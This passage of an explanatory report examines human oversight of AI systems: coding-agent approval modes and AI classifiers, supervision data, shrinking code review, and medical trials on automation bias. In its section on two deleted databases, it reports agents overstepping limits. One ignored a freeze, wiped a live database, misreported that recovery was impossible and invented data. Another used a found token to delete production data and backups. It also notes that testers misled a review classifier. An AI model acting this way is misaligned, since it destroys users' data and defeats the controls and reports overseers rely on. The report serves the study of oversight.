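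The argument is much weaker for old posts. Trujillo and colleagues found a median of 372 days between a post's creation on Pinterest and the platform's decision to act on it, so another hour for human review would rarely make much difference.

The case for leaving human review until after a complaint is also weaker for account suspensions. A network could hide a suspect post immediately but have a person check the case before closing the account. Some users would post more harmful material in the meantime, so the network might also need to block their new posts until the reviewer decides.

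## Coding agents: approval settings chosen by users and companies

For most software, no law specifies who must approve a change before it takes effect. For example, an online shop that lets an AI system rewrite its checkout page can decide whether anyone reads the new code first. The company that makes the AI tool chooses the default approval settings, the programmer can usually change them, and an employer can lock them.

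Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose or make changes to software. Widely used ones include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and Copilot from GitHub, a site where many teams store their code.

### One change, from request to live site

Suppose a programmer at the shop asks an agent to fix a bug that lets customers use a discount code twice. The agent reads the relevant files, edits two of them and runs the shop's tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Once someone merges the pull request into the main version, the shop deploys that version to its live site.

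The table shows what happens at each step under the default settings described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code now starts in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can change the project's files but can't reach the internet.

| Step | Claude Code | Codex |
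|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit project files | Goes ahead, but the classifier checks changes to protected files | Goes ahead, except in protected folders |
| Run tests | Classifier checks most commands | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |
| Open a pull request | Goes ahead unless the classifier finds a problem, such as a leaked password | Asks the user, because it needs the network |
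| Merge | Classifier blocks it if no human has approved the pull request | Asks the user |
| Deploy to the live site | Classifier blocks it | Asks the user |

When Claude Code blocks an action, the programmer can in many cases lift the block by naming that exact action in the chat. After three blocks in a row, the program goes back to prompting for approval.

Claude Code also lets the agent send changes straight to the main version of the project without a pull request, so the rule on merging doesn't cover them. If the shop deploys these changes automatically, the discount fix could go live before anyone has read it. The shop can prevent this by setting its code-hosting site to refuse direct changes, and Anthropic notes that this protection still applies in auto mode.

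Copilot's cloud agent makes its changes on a separate copy of the code before asking for review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change can't supply one. Automated tests and other workflows may have access to passwords, so they don't run until someone clicks a button. Project administrators can turn off this requirement, although GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that unreviewed code could then gain access to those secrets.

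Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's review count as a required approval. This setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). In the announcement, GitHub doesn't say whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot wrote.

### From asking the user to asking a classifier

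Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all run on the programmer's own computer, and each lets the programmer turn off approval requests there. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, Codex has an option nicknamed "yolo", and Cursor has "Run Everything". Employers can restrict these choices. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each works on its own machine.

The defaults changed quickly in 2026. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, Claude Code still asked before every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and later for every plan. Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that Cursor made a similar classifier its recommended default on 29 May, a week after it stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users. New users who know to do so can get the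 same effect by choosing another mode and leaving its list of trusted commands empty.

Users don't always notice when their approval setting changes. In a Cursor forum post, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that a pre-ticked box beside a single approval had switched the setting for everything. Cursor agreed that this wasn't clear enough.

The companies' main argument is that users had stopped reading permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules so broad that they amounted to a bypass. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows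 a Python program that deletes every file.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers and changed the text of one prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 and still missed 110. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at the shop would. They had also been answering many routine prompts. A person who saw only the few cases that a classifier flagged as uncertain might do better.

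OpenAI offers a comparable reviewer in Codex, although approval requests still go to the user by default. Trębacz and colleagues describe an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person answered three requests instead of 720. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

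These results come from companies that profit when agents run for longer. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But the evidence that routine prompts work badly is convincing, since a person who refuses one dangerous command in seven provides little protection. The evidence that the classifiers are safe enough is weaker, because it depends heavily on tests the companies designed or paid for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

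### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest public study of these habits is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. The researchers followed whole sessions in Claude Code and took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

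Experienced Claude Code users manually approved less of its work but interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Stepping in also helps only if the user is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest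 one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen for that long.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

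The share of irreversible actions is small, but a single task can involve hundreds of calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 250 calls would take two on average. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would make most tasks safer than this average suggests and a few much riskier.

The study covers one company's customers, and users of other agents may behave differently. Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, which would make the 73% too high, but people may also have checked some results later, outside the data, which would make it too low. The sample counts actions rather than projects, so it gives extra weight to fields such as programming, where each job takes many steps. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security exercises.

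Anthropic argues from these findings that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The prompt data supports that for programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. It is much weaker evidence for law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### Twice the pull requests, less human review

A programmer who ignores the approval prompts may still expect a colleague to read the pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this review changed at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

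The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues estimated that the tools multiplied pull requests by about 1.5, based on comparing developers before and after adoption and with coworkers in the same months. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

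Total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get an approval with no comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

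The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues also found that developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately busy with repairs in the following two weeks. But a reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, and developers often fix faults with another change instead. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a reversal. Less human review could even lower the reversal rate, because fewer people would read the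 code closely enough to spot mistakes.

The number of reversals can also grow while their share of pull requests stays steady or falls. For developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026, the study estimates that reversals per person rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Customers were therefore exposed to more changes that had to be undone, even though the share fell.

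This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Data from open projects shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, so a few very active people may account for it.

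### Two deleted databases

Reviewing code doesn't help when the agent acts directly on a live system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. Around the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

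Lemkin had imposed the freeze only by telling the agent about it in conversation. The agent still had access to the live database, and nothing outside the model checked its commands against his instruction. It had also filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, even though he had repeatedly told it not to invent data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code would no longer touch customers' data. It also promised to make it easier to restore backups and to add a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but can't change anything. The separation matters most because it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

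Makers of coding agents now give more force to instructions in the chat. Anthropic says its classifier treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. To guarantee the block, the user has to write a "deny" rule, which applies in every mode.

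Keeping test and live databases separate does not protect the live one if the agent can find credentials for it. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted his company's live database. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The token was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its recent backups.

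Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions through that route no longer take effect immediately. Like a position limit in automated trading, the delay can limit damage even if no one understands why the agent acted. A token with narrower permissions, or backups stored elsewhere, would also have contained the damage. PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands without being asked, but they did not prevent the deletion.

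### When the software serves a bank, an auditor or a patient

Users and companies can no longer choose to skip review when the software falls under sector rules. These rules rarely mention coding agents, but they cover changes to software whether a person or an agent writes them.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems. The detailed rules also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it (separation of duties). In an emergency, a firm can make a change first but must document and approve it afterwards.

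Financial reporting law has a similar effect on American listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must test them too. The Act doesn't mention pull requests, but the controls would be weak if one programmer could change the program that adds up revenue without anyone else noticing. Auditors therefore look at who can change such programs and who approved each change, so companies usually require approval from someone other than whoever wrote the change, and keep a record of it.

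Makers of medical devices must record who reviewed and approved each design change. ISO 13485, the international standard that the FDA's quality rules adopted in February 2026, also requires approval before they implement the change. They must keep the records for at least the expected life of the device or two years after its release, whichever is longer.

An agent complicates separation of duties because it often works under the programmer's own account. If a programmer approves a change that an agent wrote at her request, the record may show two steps even though only one person was involved. GitHub addresses this for Copilot by not counting her approval. Counting Copilot's review as the approval instead would save time, but an auditor could reasonably object that no independent person had agreed to the change.

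Compliance with these rules is better evidence that someone approved a change than that they reviewed it carefully. An approval without a comment, like those on about half the pull requests in the study by He and colleagues, would normally satisfy a rule that someone else must sign off. Few change records show whether that person had read the code.

Tool makers have begun to adjust their defaults for regulated customers. If an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions by default. The organisation's programmers can still switch to auto mode or bypass the checks.

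### What the version history leaves out

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores its history as a series of commits. Each commit records the state of every file, the commit before it, a short message, and a name and time for both the author and whoever saved it. Anyone with the history can see which lines changed and restore the old ones.

The author's name on a commit comes from a setting on the computer, so a commit that an agent wrote can carry the programmer's name. Companies that label AI-written work separately don't always get consistent records either. In the study by He and colleagues, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI tools had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written.

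A commit also omits the request the agent received, the files it read, the tests that failed along the way, and any permission a person gave or refused. Teams often combine several commits into one before merging, which removes the intermediate steps from the main history. Git does not record actions outside the code, so it would not have recorded either database deletion.

Agent logs fill some of these gaps. Codex can record each command, its result, and whether a user or a setting approved it. But log export is off by default, and when a company turns it on, the text of users' requests stays hidden unless the company chooses to include it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, when the company's own security software reports that Codex did something unusual on a computer, another AI system searches the full logs for the original request, what the agent did and which actions were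 approved.

As with the refill log, these records don't show why the agent acted, and the agent's own account may not help. After the deletion at SaaStr, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but it wrote this in reply to Lemkin's questions, and it is poor evidence of what led to the command. The more important log entries show that the agent was told to change nothing and ran the command anyway, with no approval in between.

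## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Rules requiring human review are based on the assumption that reviewers will often notice mistakes. An approval in a log doesn't confirm this, because it shows only that someone had the chance to stop a change. Researchers can test the assumption by putting errors into a system's advice and measuring how people respond.

### Doctors given faulty advice

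In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

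*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

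The scores cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. This gap doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors, because the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had to solve those cases alone, while doctors in the other group had good advice. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

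The European Data Protection Supervisor describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

People also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*. If the doctors had obtained the same answers from GPT-4 and copied them, they would have scored much higher than they did using their own judgement.

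A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, combinations may now do worse than AI alone on more tasks, because AI has overtaken people on more of them.

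### Twenty errors in a thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors in the decisions she checks. If she checks every decision before it takes effect, she will stop 10 errors a day. If she checks a random 10%, her sample will contain an average of two errors a day, and she will catch one of them. On about 36% of days she will catch none.

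Random sampling stops few errors, but it can help measure how common they are. Over 20 days, the reviewer would check 2,000 decisions containing about 40 errors, and report 20. Her employer might conclude that the system is wrong 1% of the time, which is half the true rate. The employer can estimate the share of errors she misses by planting known errors among her cases. If she catches half of the planted errors, and they are as hard to spot as real ones, the employer should double her count. Utah's concordance figures need a similar correction, since an error that the doctor misses counts as agreement.

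Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The table shows the results of full review if the same reviewer overturns some of the 980 correct decisions.

| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | New errors a day | Total errors a day after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 2% | 19.6 | 29.6 |

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. In this example, *f* has to stay below about 1.02%. If the reviewer spoils 1% of the right outputs, a full day of review barely reduces the number of errors, and at 2% it leaves more errors than the system made alone.

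A more accurate system makes this harder. If only 0.2% of its decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 1,000 correct decisions. She would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors because, as the EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. A heavy caseload could have the same effect, which is a concern for the developers who now approve twice as many changes without comment.

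Like a concordance rate, the formula weights all mistakes equally. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrongly overturned decision, full review is worthwhile as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about 10% of correct decisions. A reviewer can therefore increase the number of errors and still reduce the total harm.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis before giving a final one. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

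The test left out much of ordinary medicine. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the emergency cases came from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When a file lacked the answer to a question, the software that supplied the information could generate one. Clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records and corrected 13 reference diagnoses, so some of the answers used for scoring may also have been wrong. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that such complex cases usually go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not include in the comparison.

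These limits are unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. The study is strong evidence that the system diagnoses written cases better than a generalist working alone. But the doctors did not review the system's answers, so their score doesn't show whether their review would add or remove errors.

Out of 100 difficult cases, the system gets about 83 right and the doctors get about 36 right. The published scores don't show how many of the system's roughly 17 errors are among the cases the doctors got right. It could be all of them, in which case the doctors have the knowledge to correct every error, or none, in which case their own diagnoses would correct nothing.

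The effect of review also depends on when the doctor overrules the system. The score would fall to about 36 if she always substituted her own diagnosis and stay at 83 if she never did. If she corrected five of the system's 17 errors, review would help only if she changed fewer than five (about 6%) of its 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Checking a diagnosis is a different task from making one. She may recognise that a rare disease fits the test results even if she would never have thought of it, but a plausible suggestion may stop her from looking further.

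A direct test of what a reviewer adds would assign some cases to the system alone and others to the system with a reviewer, then compare the final errors. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use the system alongside their usual care. UA.News reports that researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study will test the system on real patients, but it won't measure the reviewer's contribution.

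### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

Breast screening offers better evidence on how much review is necessary. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI.

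In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Sánchez reports that the arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, two radiologists still read about 12% of the mammograms.

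Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The extra cancers could have been mostly harmless, with dangerous ones still missed, so Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

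AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The estimated rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

The MASAI trial supports giving low-risk cases less review, but not removing review altogether, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AI both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't show which function accounted for the extra detection.

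In the earlier example, the reviewer could catch more errors by using a risk score to choose which 10% of decisions to check. If half of the 20 errors fell in the riskiest 10%, she would see 10 errors and catch five, compared with one in a random sample. This works only if the score identifies decisions the system is likely to get wrong, and it would not have flagged the refill.

### Loss of skill

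Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of the colonoscopies that doctors there performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

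The six-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the study was observational, and the before and after groups differed in sex and use of sedation. Zhou notes that adjusting for such differences may not have removed their effect. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

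A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

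In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. The largest falls within the Norwegian trial's confidence intervals are 24% among experienced doctors and 21% among the others. However, the two measures differ, and the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill at spotting the smallest ones.

Another study followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The evidence is too mixed to show that AI generally erodes skill. A hospital could check whether its own doctors are losing skill by having them do some procedures without AI and tracking what they find.

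### Explanations and warnings

Reviewers who see a system's reasons may spot a flaw in them or may find them convincing. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing, sometimes with a machine-learning system's recommendation and an explanation of it. Their choices were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to interpret.

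Other experiments have had mixed results. The EDPS cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations increased overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce it, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. "The patient's symptoms suit this drug" sounds reasonable but gives a doctor little to test, while a link to a cited case lets a lawyer compare the quotation with the original. Reviewers are most likely to catch an error when they can check the explanation against something outside the system without redoing the whole task.

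A warning can help even if it gives no reasons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation they received came with a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

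That is a useful gain for something easy to add, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The warnings may also work less well on real errors than on the ones the researchers planted. If several language models share the misunderstanding behind an error, the traffic light could be green.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to protect the people affected.

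Employers can easily undermine human review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were supposed to check automated notices demanding that people repay welfare benefits. Managers rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed the notices without proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also cites a European study in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

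The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests several ways to keep reviewers effective. In X-ray security screening, for example, software inserts images of fake threats at unpredictable times and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them. This keeps her alert and measures her catch rate.

It also suggests having two people review critical decisions. How much this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each catches half of the 20 errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions. If either can overturn a decision, together they stop 15 errors but create about 20. If both must agree, they stop only five but create almost none. The second rule leaves fewer errors in total, but the first may be better when missing an error is much more harmful than overturning a correct decision. Real reviewers tend to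 make some of the same mistakes, so a second person usually helps less than in this example.

### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Reviewers who miss many errors can't make a bad system safe, but their presence makes it easier to defend. An agency may therefore introduce a system that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

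The EDPS gives a similar warning and adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, reviewers may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a collision.

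A reviewer who catches half the errors and rarely changes a correct decision to a wrong one still helps, so reviewers' mistakes don't by themselves justify removing them and leaving everything else unchanged. The argument from reviewers' mistakes is strongest against using review as a reason to approve a system. An agency could instead first show that the system is good enough without a reviewer, then test separately whether review improves it.

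The EDPS recommends adding public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations justify their use of a system and publish the results of tests on their human oversight. For some uses, such as software that tries to recognise job applicants' emotions, the EDPS thinks no amount of review is enough and organisations should reject the system.

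### Accountability, contestability and consent

Even if a reviewer made a system's decisions slightly less accurate, accountability could be one reason to involve a person. A doctor or lawyer can explain a decision to the person it harmed and lose her licence if she was negligent, while software can't face a professional penalty. But it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if she had real control over the decision. If she had four seconds per case, it makes more sense to blame the manager who set that pace.

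People also need to be able to contest decisions. An applicant refused a loan may know that her credit file contains someone else's records, or that her income was low because of an unusual year. A human reviewer can consider facts the system didn't collect and question whether the rule itself makes sense. The EDPS suggests giving people a clear way to appeal, which supports reviewing decisions on request more than reviewing every case beforehand.

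Consent matters when someone agrees to a service because she believes a person will decide. If a patient thinks a doctor will decide on her refill but only software does, she has not received what she agreed to, even if the software is more accurate. Similarly, the contract claim against UnitedHealth doesn't depend on whether the denials were medically correct. Consent can also justify automation, since a patient who understands the risks may prefer an immediate refill to a two-day wait for a doctor. She can only make that choice if she knows who or what decides and has a human alternative she can afford. If a doctor reviews the decision in name only, she loses that choice because she believes the doctor made it.
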